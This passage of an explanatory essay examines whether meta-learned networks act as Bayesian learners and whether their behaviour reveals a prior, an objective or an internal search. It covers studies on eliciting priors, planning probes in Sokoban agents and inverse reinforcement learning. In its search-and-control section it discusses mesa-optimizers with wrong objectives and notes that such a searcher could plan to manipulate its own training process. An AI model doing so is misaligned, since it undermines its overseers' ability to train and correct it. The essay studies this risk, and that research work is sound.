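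A Bayes-optimal learner with the cap as its prior would give the opposite pole zero probability no matter how much data it saw, but these networks behaved as if their prior covered the whole sphere. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise proves that, for tasks with a simple shared geometry, networks trained on diverse tasks can succeed in regions where the training distribution has zero density. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the shift from memorizing to generalizing also occurs when the training tasks are unevenly spread.

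All of this work used problems where the wider rule is also simple. Ridge regression takes one line to write down and works on the whole sphere, so a network that learns it for the training tasks also solves the other tasks. Many real families of tasks have no such rule, or have one that is hard to find.

*Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020) tested whether a network learns the rule that generates its tasks or only their statistics. It compared people with a standard recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning, using two families of tasks. One family came from a compositional grammar, a set of rules for building larger patterns out of simple parts. The other was a control family with comparable statistical complexity but without that structure. People did better on the grammar tasks, and the network did better on the control tasks.

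A Bayes-optimal learner would use the grammar, because knowing it helps to predict the rest of a pattern. The result suggests that the network relied mainly on simpler regularities. Its performance alone would not have revealed this, because several strategies can score reasonably well. The comparison does not show how much of the grammar the network missed. People have a lifetime of experience with structured patterns, so their advantage may come as much from their own prior as from the network's shortcomings.

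### Measuring a prior from outside

Nobody can list the tasks in the text that trained a large language model, so researchers have tried to recover its prior from its answers. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) used a method from psychology. The experimenter shows the model some data and asks for an estimate, generates new data from that estimate, shows the new data to the model in a fresh prompt, and repeats these steps to form a chain of estimates. If the model draws each estimate at random from its posterior, their distribution eventually matches the prior. The experimenters ran 100 such chains with GPT-4.

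The two coins show why this works and how it can fail. Suppose the learner's prior gives the 90% coin a probability of 20%. In each round, the learner sees one toss and names a coin, which the experimenter tosses for the next round. The learner's posterior for the 90% coin is 69% after heads and about 3% after tails. If it names coins with these probabilities, it will name the 90% coin in 20% of rounds in the long run, which matches its prior. If it always names the more probable coin, it will name the 90% coin after every head and the 10% coin after every tail. Each coin will then be named half the time, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the learner's prior is 50%.

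So the method works only if in-context learning is Bayesian and the model answers by sampling. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines the sampling requirement and proposes a way to tell whether a language model is answering randomly or deterministically. Even a correctly measured prior may apply only to the kind of question used to measure it. *AutoElicit* (2024), a method for getting statistical priors from language models, therefore does not assume that a model uses its stated prior when it learns from examples. It tests this by fitting a simple statistical model to the language model's predictions, which gives an estimate of the prior the language model uses, and comparing that estimate with the stated prior.

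### Are language models' predictions Bayesian?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing the prior. It applies to data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. If a Bayesian learner generates the next few tosses from its own probabilities and then treats them as real, its forecast may go up or down. On average, though, the forecast must stay the same, because the generated tosses contain no new information.

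The coin rule from the first section, (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2), passes the test. After three heads, it gives the next toss an 80% chance of heads. If the learner generates another head, the forecast rises to 5/6, and if it generates a tail, the forecast falls to 4/6. The weighted average is 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 4/6, which is again 80%. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It holds for any prior, provided the learner treats the order of the data as irrelevant.

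Falck and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families. They gave each model 50 coin tosses, let it continue the sequence many times, and checked whether the continuations drifted more than a Bayesian learner's would. Most models passed over 25 further tosses, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common over 100 further tosses. With numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records written in ordinary language.

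With this much data, the reference learner's prior hardly affects the comparison. Replacing an even prior on the coin's bias with one that strongly favours tails changed the acceptable range by about 0.0001. The failures are therefore not a sign that the experimenters guessed the wrong prior.

These results are evidence that the models did not treat the data as repeated draws from one source. They do not show that the models depart from the distribution of their training text, because much of that text is not made of repeated independent draws. Someone typing out "random" coin tosses tends to switch between heads and tails too often, and a document can change subject after a list. A perfect predictor's forecasts would drift on such text, so it would fail the test. Falck's group partly allowed for this by relying mainly on short continuations. They also suggest that instruction tuning, the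 later training that makes a model follow requests, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coins than the largest GPT-3 model. If so, part of the departure comes from a training stage with a different objective.

A later reply, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), accepts that current language models are not exactly Bayesian on such data. Transformers process tokens together with their positions, so shuffling the examples can change the prediction. The paper argues that the useful question is how much this increases the log-loss. If each of the model's predictions is close to a Bayesian learner's, its total log-loss will be close too, even though the model fails an exact test of Bayesian behavior.

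*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) measured whether the predictions are close and reports that they often are not. It tested language models from several families and years in two environments where a model runs experiments to find a hidden answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, none updated its beliefs accurately in either environment. As experiments accumulated, an ideal procedure eventually gave the correct answer a probability that was, on average, more than 30 percentage points higher than any model's. An error that large affects which experiments a model chooses as well as what it concludes.

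A Bayesian description can be useful even when it is only roughly true. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a system's departures from it can themselves be informative. For language models, though, the claim that the training distribution is the prior is currently a starting hypothesis, and particular predictions derived from it are unsafe to rely on without checking.

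### How literally to take the claim

The claim that trained networks act on that prior is close to literally true for a small network trained to convergence with new tasks in every trial, as long as it is given histories similar to those in training. When the list of training tasks is finite, the prior is better understood as depending on the tasks, the network's size and the length of training together. It can be much wider than the list, so a designer cannot determine it from the training data alone.

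Almost all the evidence for such widening comes from networks that only predict. It may not carry over to a learner that acts, because a learner that never tries an option gets no data about it. The evidence also doesn't suggest that a network would correct wrong task frequencies in its training sample. If a sample of two-lever tasks contains too few good ones, the network has still trained on both kinds, and no simpler rule would lead it to the true share of good ones.

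## Does Bayes-optimal behaviour show that the learner has an objective?

Trained networks can come very close to Bayes-optimal behaviour. Saying that such a network has an objective can mean at least three things: that its behaviour maximises some quantity, that it represents that quantity, or that it searches for actions that score well on that representation. Bayes-optimality establishes only the first, and only on the training distribution.

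### A table, a planner and a list of cut-offs

In the lever game with p = 0.2, the optimal learner tries the uncertain lever first. Its whole policy fits in a short table.

| What has happened so far | Next pull |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Uncertain lever |
| The uncertain lever has paid 1 every time | Uncertain lever |
| The uncertain lever has paid 0 | Steady lever |

A program that looks up its next pull in this table never estimates a probability or compares two options.

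A planner can play the same game by calculation. It stores a model of the game (what each lever pays in each kind of task, and the prior of 0.2) and a scoring rule, which adds up the payments. At each decision, it calculates the expected total from the remaining pulls for each option and picks the option with the larger total. Before the first pull, the totals are 6.32 for trying the uncertain lever and 6 for ignoring it. If the uncertain lever pays 1, they are 9 for staying with it and 5.4 for leaving. If it pays 0, they are 5.4 for switching to the steady lever immediately and 4.8 for pulling the uncertain lever once more before switching.

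In training, the two programs meet only 19 situations, one before the first pull and two before each of the other nine. They choose the same lever in all 19, so both are Bayes-optimal, and watching them play training tasks will never distinguish them.

A program can also make the same 19 choices by tracking beliefs without calculating returns. Suppose it updates the probability of a good task by Bayes' rule and compares it with a stored cut-off, which is 0.13 with ten pulls left and rises to 0.6 with one left. The payments in the game determined those cut-offs, but the program doesn't contain the payments or any rule for scoring them, so it represents what is probably true but not what would be good.

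Looking inside the programs would tell them apart. Suppose someone changes the planner's scoring rule so that every paying pull counts as 1, whatever its size, and leaves its model of the game alone. Ten steady pulls now score 10 and trying the uncertain lever scores 9.2 on average, so the planner stops exploring. Neither the table nor the list of cut-offs has a scoring rule to change. Setting the cut-off program's prior to zero would also stop it from exploring, but that would change a belief. Locating an objective in a real network therefore requires finding a part that the network uses to judge outcomes, not just one that changes the behaviour when altered.

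Even a bottle cap's behaviour maximises some function, so saying only that a learner's behaviour maximises something tells us very little. Bayes-optimality is more informative because the quantity being maximised, the outer return, is specified in advance. It still doesn't constrain what the learner does after histories that never occur in training, such as an uncertain lever giving a reward of 1 and then 0. Performing well is also different from being directed at a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a measure of goal-directedness that takes an agent's capabilities into account. When the measure's developers applied it to language models, they found that it was distinct from performance.

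Success on a task too large for a lookup table is good evidence that a network has compressed its history, but not that it plans. In a two-armed, win-or-lose bandit with 20 pulls, about 275 billion different histories could precede the last pull, so a network can't plausibly have memorised an action for each. But the optimal player needs only the number of wins and losses on each arm, and those four counts have just 8,855 possible combinations over the whole trial. A smooth function from the four counts to an action could cover every combination without any search.

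### The dispute over "spontaneous" learning algorithms

People confused these claims in a 2020 argument on an AI safety research forum. A post there summarised an interview with Matt Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind. Botvinick said his group had trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks and found, apparently to its surprise, that the network had become a second learning algorithm. According to the post, the group thought this required only a system with memory, a reinforcement-learning algorithm to train its weights, and a sequence of similar inputs.

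Some readers took the result as a sign that mesa-optimizers arise easily. They reasoned that if ordinary training produces a learner inside the learner, that inner learner might well have its own goals. In a follow-up post, one participant called the result significant evidence that existing machine learning commonly produces mesa-optimization. The participant then revised this to "only a small amount of evidence", but still expected mismatched objectives to be a frequent problem.

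Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result was extremely basic reinforcement-learning theory. An agent that doesn't know which arm is best has to look at what its earlier pulls produced, just as a network playing Pong has to look at where the ball is. The theory of partially observable problems already implies this. Shah argued that a policy's ordinary dependence on its observations looked like a discovery because researchers had long called methods that solve bandits "learning algorithms". He accepted that one could reasonably describe the network as having a learning algorithm, but objected that readers were changing their minds because of a result they should have predicted.

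Shah also distinguished two possible meanings of "mesa-optimization". If it means that the weights encode a search algorithm, he thought the result was roughly zero evidence for it. If it means that a trained policy adapts without further changes to its weights, he couldn't see how an intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning could fail to do so. Another participant agreed and gave what seems to be the decisive reason, that the experiments provided no evidence about the models' internal structure.

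One commenter suggested that the policy might follow a simple rule. In a task with two images, it could, 90% of the time, pick the image that had given the best rewards over the last ten steps, and pick at random otherwise. This policy would improve with experience. The reply was that such play-the-winner rules are suboptimal, whereas these networks appear to track sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the history that keep everything relevant to acting well, such as the counts of wins and losses.

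That reply works against the crude rule, because a network that earns the optimal return can't be following a rule that earns less. The simulation test of Mikulik and colleagues also supports the claim that the optimal learner's state can be recovered from the network's memory. But the reply doesn't support the view that optimal behaviour is evidence of an objective. The program with cut-offs tracks the sufficient statistic of the lever game perfectly without representing what it maximises.

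Optimal behaviour doesn't even guarantee a compact representation of beliefs. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) ran the simulation test on a wider set of tasks, including bandits whose arms change over time and a game in which the agent can pay to listen for a tiger before choosing a door. Conventional networks like Duan's could reach optimal policies without their memories becoming equivalent to the compact optimal belief. Training a separate module to predict upcoming observations and rewards produced a representation closer to that belief. This module passed a summary of the history to a second network, which chose the actions. In harder tasks that required active information seeking, only this design learned the optimal policy. The design makes beliefs easier to find, but it doesn't do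 the same for an objective. The module learns by predicting rewards, but the network that chooses actions receives only the summary, and nothing in the design makes that network compare the rewards of different actions.

Part of the dispute was about where learning begins. The follow-up post used the weather as an example. A predictor that has learned that rain usually lasts for several days will predict more rain after one wet day. If the length and pattern of wet spells also drift over the years, a good predictor has to keep re-estimating them from recent days, and it starts to look like a general-purpose learning algorithm. The predictor doesn't need a goal at any stage. The main reason to expect inner learners is that outer training can adjust the weights only after an action, so any adaptation that the action itself requires has to happen inside the network. That is a good argument for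 learned adaptation, but it doesn't show that the network has a goal or contains a search.

### Search and control

The forum discussion also produced a distinction between search and control. A system that searches generates candidate actions or plans, scores them and takes the best. A controller responds to its situation in ways that steer towards an outcome, without considering alternatives. For example, a thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees by switching the heating on when the room is cold. Hubinger and colleagues restricted the term "mesa-optimizer" to systems that search.

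The best reason to single out search is that a searcher in an unfamiliar situation can find effective plans that training never rewarded, because it chooses actions using its objective and its model of the world. If that model covers its own training process, those plans could include manipulating that process. A searcher with the wrong objective may therefore pursue it very effectively in an unfamiliar situation, whereas a thermostat is more likely to just stop working.

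But learned controllers can be more complex than thermostats. A controller that contains a learning procedure can adapt to situations its designers didn't foresee and behave in new ways. It can also copy the behaviour of an agent that searches. In a forum discussion about whether the smallest circuit that solves a task could be a mesa-optimizer, one suggestion was that such a circuit might never search and still implement the policy of an agent that does, which would be "exactly as concerning". The absence of search would therefore not be enough to show that such a system is safe.

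The distinction between the table and the planner matters more the further deployment differs from training. In the lever game's 19 situations, the two behave identically, so anyone concerned only with those situations can ignore how the program works. In new situations, search can extend the behaviour to cases that training never covered. Identical behaviour in training therefore doesn't show how the system would behave elsewhere.

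### Direct and amortised optimisation

Learners also differ in when the optimisation happens. A direct optimiser works out a good action for each problem when the problem arrives. Amortised optimisation happens during training, over many problems, and produces a function that maps each new problem straight to an answer. A learned direct optimiser is close to what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. Some systems combine the two approaches. Strong chess programs, for example, use a trained network to suggest promising moves and then search among their consequences.

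Amortised inference explains how the inner learner forms its beliefs, but not how it chooses an action. The planner recalculates expected returns before each pull. The program with cut-offs doesn't, because whoever computed the cut-offs had already compared the returns. A trained network could work in either way, or partly in both ways.

Direct optimisation matters because it can work on problems that training didn't contain. If the planner is given a prior of 0.1 and the trial is lengthened to a hundred pulls, it will recalculate and start trying the uncertain lever. The list of cut-offs ends at ten pulls, so it doesn't cover this case. More computing time can also improve a direct optimiser's choices without further training. If a network optimises directly, knowing its objective should therefore help to predict what it will do in new situations.

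Amortised optimisation is worth studying because exact planning is usually infeasible, so a capable inner learner must take shortcuts, and training rewards shortcuts that work on the training tasks. The resulting system may steer reliably towards an outcome without representing that outcome anywhere. Researchers who looked inside such a system for an objective would find none, but this would not show that the system was harmless. To predict its behaviour, they would need to study its training tasks and how the network generalises from them.

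### What researchers have found inside trained networks

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce an internal planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game without a built-in model of its rules. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to the network's internal activity, to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square. The probes predicted these directions far more accurately from the network's activity than from the raw board, and the predicted directions formed routes from boxes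 to targets.

These routes looked like the product of a search. They grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, and in some examples the network dropped a blocked route for a longer one that worked. Making the agent stand still for five steps at the start gave it time to improve its plan. The researchers also edited the plans by changing the network's activity. In levels with a short path and a long one, they marked the short path as unused and pointed the agent towards the long one. The agent took the long path and solved the level in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer edited. Edits based on random probes succeeded about 30% of the time. Similar edits to the route of a box succeeded 56% to 81% of the time, which was still much better than random ones.

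These interventions show that the plans affect what the agent does. The agent took a different route but still solved the puzzle, so they don't show how the network judges one plan to be better than another. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it evaluates plans by their predicted consequences, and their evidence for evaluation comes mainly from examples in which a plan improved. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the planning algorithm in more detail, using the network's learned filters and how its activity changes over time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also finds plans that affect behaviour. It reports that the agent sometimes paces about to gain time until its plan has settled, and it leaves the question of "what *goal* a model has" to further research.

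The Sokoban results make it more plausible that a trained network could search internally. They don't show that a meta-learned learner does so, because the Sokoban network has no hidden task to infer. The player can see the whole board, and the aim is the same in every level.

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) studied a transformer that had to infer its task. They found that its behaviour resembled planning, but its internal computation did not. They gave it a record of exploration in a new maze, including where the reward was, and asked it for the best action from a given square. In an open 5×5 grid, the record often needed to include the reward only once. When the record contained only a roundabout route, the transformer took a shortcut in over 60% of simulations, compared with 2% for a chance policy.

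The researchers then looked for two standard ways of doing this. One is to store each position's value, meaning the reward an optimal agent could still expect from there. In the grid, probes could decode such values, but they did better when the researchers defined value by straight-line distance to the reward instead of by the moves available. In branching mazes, the decoded values were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the agent through the maze. The other way is to plan a path when the network has to choose. That would require the network to retrieve the places between its position and the reward, but it still chose correctly when the researchers blocked its access to those places.

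Instead, it used different methods in different mazes. In the grid, it seems to have built a map, computed the angle from its position to the reward and moved in that direction. In the branching mazes, it marked the route from the entrance to the reward while reading the record, before it knew where it would start. Unless its position was on that route, it went back towards the entrance by default. This is nearly always right, because only six of the 127 positions in the test maze require going deeper.

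Marking a route backwards from the reward is arguably planning done in advance, so the study is stronger evidence against planning at the moment of choice than against planning in general. It still shows that inferring a mechanism from skilful behaviour is risky. Fang and Rajan contrast their result with earlier work, including that of Wang and colleagues, which inferred a form of planning from the behaviour of meta-learned agents. The comparison is indirect, because the networks and tasks differed and Fang and Rajan trained theirs to predict optimal actions, not to earn reward. Their network represents where the reward is, which is a belief about the task, but the study doesn't identify a part that scores outcomes.

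Values would be closer to an objective than beliefs about location, and in theory a transformer can compute them. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes weights, worked out by another group, with which each layer performs one round of temporal-difference learning on the experience in the input. This standard method estimates the value of a state as w·φ, where φ is a list of numbers describing the state and w is a list of adjustable weights. Each round changes w to

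w + Σ (R + γ w·φ′ − w·φ) φ,

where the sum runs over the steps in the input, R is the reward after each step, φ′ describes the next state and γ discounts later rewards. The bracket measures how far the old estimate was from the reward received plus the estimated value of what came next. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this line of theory by asking how much memory the calculation needs for a given accuracy.

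A network with these weights would represent expected reward, which is the kind of quantity the planner compares. The construction shows only that such weights exist, not that any particular trained network has them. A network could also estimate values without choosing the actions with the highest estimates. To show that a trained network uses its estimates to choose actions, researchers would have to find the estimates, alter them and see whether its choices changed to match.

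*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes roughly this kind of experiment on a simpler sort of agent, one that receives its goal as an input. It reports that the agent headed for the nearest region whose internal representation resembled the goal's, even when it could have reached the goal itself by a shorter path. When the experimenters made a patch of the environment resemble the goal, the agent often detoured into it, even on runs where it went on to reach the true goal. The paper concludes that similarity to the goal acts as an implicit reward. Of all these results, this one comes closest to identifying an objective. But the experimenters supplied the goal, and the detours could instead reflect a false belief, if the agent wanted only the true goal and mistook the patch for it.

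## Can the learner's prior and objective be told apart from its behaviour?

A false belief and a different goal can produce the same behaviour. Someone who observed everything a Bayes-optimal learner does on its training tasks could at best infer how much weight it gives each task. The learner may give a task a lot of weight because it treats the task as probable or because it treats the task's rewards as especially valuable, and its choices on the training tasks don't show which.

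### Trading belief against value

Write G_θ(π) for the expected return of policy π on task θ, so that the outer return is

J(π) = Σ_θ p(θ) × G_θ(π).

Now take a learner for which every reward in task θ counts c(θ) times as much, where c(θ) is any positive number, and give it the prior

q(θ) = p(θ) / [Z × c(θ)], with Z = Σ_θ p(θ) / c(θ).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. When this learner adds up its tasks, each c(θ) cancels and the total is J(π)/Z. Every policy's score changes by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This also works in the middle of a trial, because Bayes' rule multiplies each task's weight by P(h | θ), which is the same for both learners. (The constant changes how much a payment counts, not the number that reaches the network, so both learners see the same evidence.)

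In the lever game, compare a plain learner, which has a prior of 0.2 and counts all payments equally, with a weighted learner, which has a prior of 0.1 but counts payments in good tasks 2.25 times as much. For the plain learner, trying the uncertain lever is worth 6.32 and ignoring it is worth 6. For the weighted learner, trying it is worth

0.1 × 2.25 × 10 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 7.11,

and ignoring it is worth 0.1 × 2.25 × 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.75. Both totals are 1.125 times the plain learner's, so the two learners always agree. The number 2.25 comes from the odds of a good task, which are 1 to 4 for the plain learner and 1 to 9 for the weighted one.

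Any prior above 0.13 leads to the same choices in a ten-pull trial, but an experimenter could tell such priors apart by changing the trial's length. A learner that counts all payments equally explores only in trials of at least two pulls if its prior is 0.5, and at least seven if its prior is 0.2. The weighted learner also needs at least seven. No change to the payments, the levers or the trial's length will separate it from the equal-counting learner with a prior of 0.2, because the constants cancel in every case.

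Offering the learner a bet doesn't separate its prior from its objective either. Suppose the experimenter sells a ticket that pays 1 if the task is good. The plain learner will pay up to 0.2 for it, which is its prior probability that the task is good. The weighted learner has a lower prior but will also pay up to 0.2, because its objective gives more weight to rewards in good tasks, where the ticket pays out.

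The difference between the prior and the objective matters when correcting a learner. If an agent avoids a risky option because it underestimates how often the option works, better information about the frequencies should help. That information may change nothing if the agent avoids the option because its objective gives success little weight. Similarly, an agent that keeps following a misleading partner may have the wrong objective, or it may just trust partners too much.

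### State-dependent utility

Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, where the "state" is whatever the decision-maker is uncertain about (here, the task). Many have long held that choices reveal beliefs, so that a person's probability for an event can be inferred from the bets they would accept. Leonard Savage gave this idea its best-known form in 1954. He listed conditions under which a person's choices look as if they maximise expected utility, and apparently only one set of probabilities fits those choices.

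*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) explains why the probabilities are not really unique. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning a prize if an event happens and winning it if the event doesn't. We would usually conclude that this person gives the event a probability of one half. But they may instead give it a probability of one third and value the prize twice as much if the event happens. Savage's result excludes this description only by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state, and choices cannot confirm that assumption.

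The second description seems less strange when the prizes are money. If the event also changes the exchange rate between two currencies, a prize with a fixed value in one currency has a varying value in the other. The probability an observer infers then depends on which currency they use, and neither is obviously the correct one.

The prior and objective are hardest to tell apart when the learner is Bayes-optimal. If a decision-maker has a single prior and maximises expected utility, its observed choices are consistent with any prior that gives every state some probability. Baccelli's *Expected Utility in 3D* (2021) adds that the probabilities and utilities can also vary with the action under consideration, which gives infinitely many more descriptions of the same preferences. Baccelli also shows that choices can sometimes identify the beliefs of a decision-maker that doesn't maximise expected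 utility, such as one that considers several priors and prepares for the worst of them.

One reply is to choose the most plausible description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants that the probabilities and utilities derived from an agent's preferences need not be its real beliefs and desires, but suggests that inference to the best explanation favours treating them as real. For a meta-learned learner, the obvious candidates are the task distribution and task rewards used in training.

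The plain description is a sensible default, but the reward in outer training gives no reason to prefer it, because the plain and weighted learners have the same policy and so get the same reward. If something inside the network favours the plain description, it must come from the architecture or the path that training took. It can also be unclear which description is the default. If good tasks make up a tenth of training and the designer triples their weight, the optimal learner acts as if it had a prior of 0.25. It also acts as if it had a prior of 0.1 and counted reward in good tasks three times as much, which is a more literal description of what the designer did.

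### A learner that only predicts

A network that only predicts has no rewards that could offset a difference in its beliefs, so we can infer much more about its prior from its behaviour. A milder ambiguity remains because trials have a limited length.

Suppose each task is a coin with bias b, and each trial has T tosses. The mixture's probability for a particular sequence with k heads is the average of b^k × (1 − b)^(T−k) over the prior. Expanding this product gives only powers of b up to b^T, so the probability depends on the prior only through its first T moments, which are the averages of b, b², …, b^T. The predictions also determine each of these moments, because the average of b^k is the probability that the first k tosses are all heads. Training on trials of length T therefore fixes the first T moments of the prior and nothing else about it.

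The two coins from earlier, with biases of 90% and 10% and a 20% chance of the first, have an average bias of 0.26 and an average squared bias of 0.17. A different prior has the same two averages, with about a 40% chance of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time and a 60% chance of a coin that never lands heads. In trials of two tosses, both priors give heads a probability of 26% at first, 65% after a head and 12% after a tail. Their predictions first differ on a third toss. After two heads, the probability of another head is 86% under the original prior and 65% under the alternative.

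Longer trials rule out more of these alternative priors, and in the limit the moments determine the whole prior. The 20-toss trials in Mikulik and colleagues' experiments already fixed the first twenty moments. The remaining uncertainty matters only if someone runs the network for longer than its training trials or wants to know its beliefs about the coin's bias rather than the tosses.

Ran Wei argues in the blog post *The Uniqueness of Agent Beliefs in Meta and Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that training for prediction singles out one set of beliefs, because only the Bayesian predictor with the correct model of the data is optimal. This holds if training reaches the optimum and "the correct model" means the correct probabilities for sequences as long as those in training. But training doesn't single out one prior over coins, since two different priors can give those sequences the same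 probabilities.

Wei tried to extend the proof to learners that act and reports that it fails. The attempt treats reinforcement learning as a kind of prediction in which the network learns to predict its own actions, each weighted by the return that follows. In ordinary prediction, the last step of the proof shows that any departure from the correct model raises the loss. That step fails when the actions are weighted by returns. Wei also notes that different combinations of rewards and beliefs about the environment can produce the same behaviour, so a better proof would not remove the ambiguity unless it also restricted the rewards.

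Wei's analysis of how such networks learn suggests that training pushes a network to model its environment mainly where the model affects valuable decisions. This fits an experimental result that Wei discusses, in which networks' memories came to omit variables that didn't affect the best policy. In the lever game, the payments already reveal the task, so a network trained on reward doesn't need to model the lamp. We therefore can't assume that the network predicts the lamp will keep accompanying payments just because it always did in training.

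### Which rewards fit the same behaviour?

A version of this problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where the aim is to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Most of the theory assumes that the observer already knows how the environment works, and even then, more than one reward function usually fits the behaviour.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish harmless ambiguity about an agent's reward, which they call representational, from experimental ambiguity. Representational ambiguity includes adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them all by the same positive number, which only changes the units. It also includes a reward that is the same everywhere, which fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards fit the agent's behaviour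 equally well in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. If an experimenter can choose how actions lead from state to state, and the agent acts optimally each time, a small number of well-chosen environments removes experimental ambiguity entirely.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which rewards fit a given policy in one environment. They assume an agent that earns a bonus for varying its actions, so it takes every action with some probability and its policy reveals more than a fixed choice would. Pick any function v that gives each state a number. The reward

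f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

then makes the policy π optimal, with v(s) as the total the agent can expect from state s. Here λ is the strength of the bonus for variety, γ discounts later rewards, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The n that are missing are the values of v.

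If v is zero everywhere, the formula describes an agent that likes each action for its own sake and never looks ahead. The corresponding learner in the lever game enjoys the act of pulling the uncertain lever until that lever fails to pay. Until someone changes what the levers do, this learner is indistinguishable from one that wants the payments.

Cao and colleagues prove that watching the same agent under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, identifies the reward up to a constant. Applying the theorem requires knowing how likely each outcome of an action is. In the lever game, the outcome of the first uncertain pull depends on p, so anyone who uses the theorem to find a meta-learned learner's reward must already have decided what the learner's prior is.

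A survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treats rewards, beliefs and discounting as joint unknowns, as economists usually have to. By their count, a problem with ten states and two actions has more than 200 unknown numbers, while the policy supplies ten. Researchers therefore have to fix some of the unknowns in advance. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities ("rational expectations"). Another approach treats the reward of one action in each state as known. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict behaviour after a change.

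If either the prior or the objective is fixed, the other can be recovered from behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis players that assumes a server wants only to win the game, restricts the form that beliefs can take, and infers what each server believes about the effect of serving in different directions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers yes-or-no decisions where the observer knows the probability that "yes" is correct, and infers how the decision-maker weighs the two kinds of error. Each decision made under uncertainty narrows the range of possible weights. If the probabilities cover everything from 0 to 1, the observer can find the weight to any desired precision.

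The phrase "the reward it is optimising" is ambiguous for a learner, because its estimate of the reward changes with experience. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) therefore tries to recover how an agent's beliefs about reward change over time, and keeps these beliefs separate from the true reward. In a bad task, the learner seems to favour the uncertain lever on its first pull and to avoid it on its second, although only its belief has changed.

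### When the learner may not be rational

All these methods assume some link between what an agent wants and what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into a policy. If nothing is assumed about the planner, every reward function fits every policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always output the observed policy. A planner that chooses the best action under one reward also behaves the same as a planner that chooses the worst action under that reward with its sign reversed.

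Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest description favours these accounts rather than ruling them out as contrived. Any description of an agent has to contain enough information to reproduce its policy, and an account that gives only the policy and says the agent wants nothing contains hardly anything more. A realistic account of the agent's values and biases is longer. The account with the reward and the planner both reversed is about as long as the realistic one. Their measure of simplicity depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions, so they argue this for reasonable languages but do not prove it for all languages.

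Their argument was about human preferences. Applied to a trained network, their two examples have different consequences. Reversing both the reward and the planner does not change what the network would do in any situation, so anyone who only wants to predict it can ignore this possibility. The planner that ignores its reward is a more serious possibility, because this supposedly degenerate description is accurate for the lookup table for the lever game.

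This also limits what an experimenter can learn from new environments. Amin and Singh's method requires the agent to act optimally in each one, but training optimises a network only for its training tasks. If the network does badly in a new maze, it may have a different objective or may just be unable to solve the maze. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that every method needs a model of how behaviour depends on reward, and that outside very narrow settings this model will be at least partly wrong. Even a small error in the model may cause a large error in the inferred reward, though it may also cause only a small one, and they work out the conditions under which the standard models still give sound answers.

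### What would separate belief from value

The plain and weighted learners differ on some tests if each answers new questions according to its own prior and weights.

| Test | Plain learner | Weighted learner |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trial in which it explores | 7 pulls | 7 pulls |
| Highest price for a ticket that pays 1 in a good task | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Predicted chance of a good task | 20% | 10% |
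| Choice when told that 10% of tasks are good | Steady lever | Uncertain lever |
| Choice between 1 in a good task and 2 in a bad one | 2 in a bad task | 1 in a good task |
| Most it would give up to make the task certainly good | 3.68 | 6.84 |

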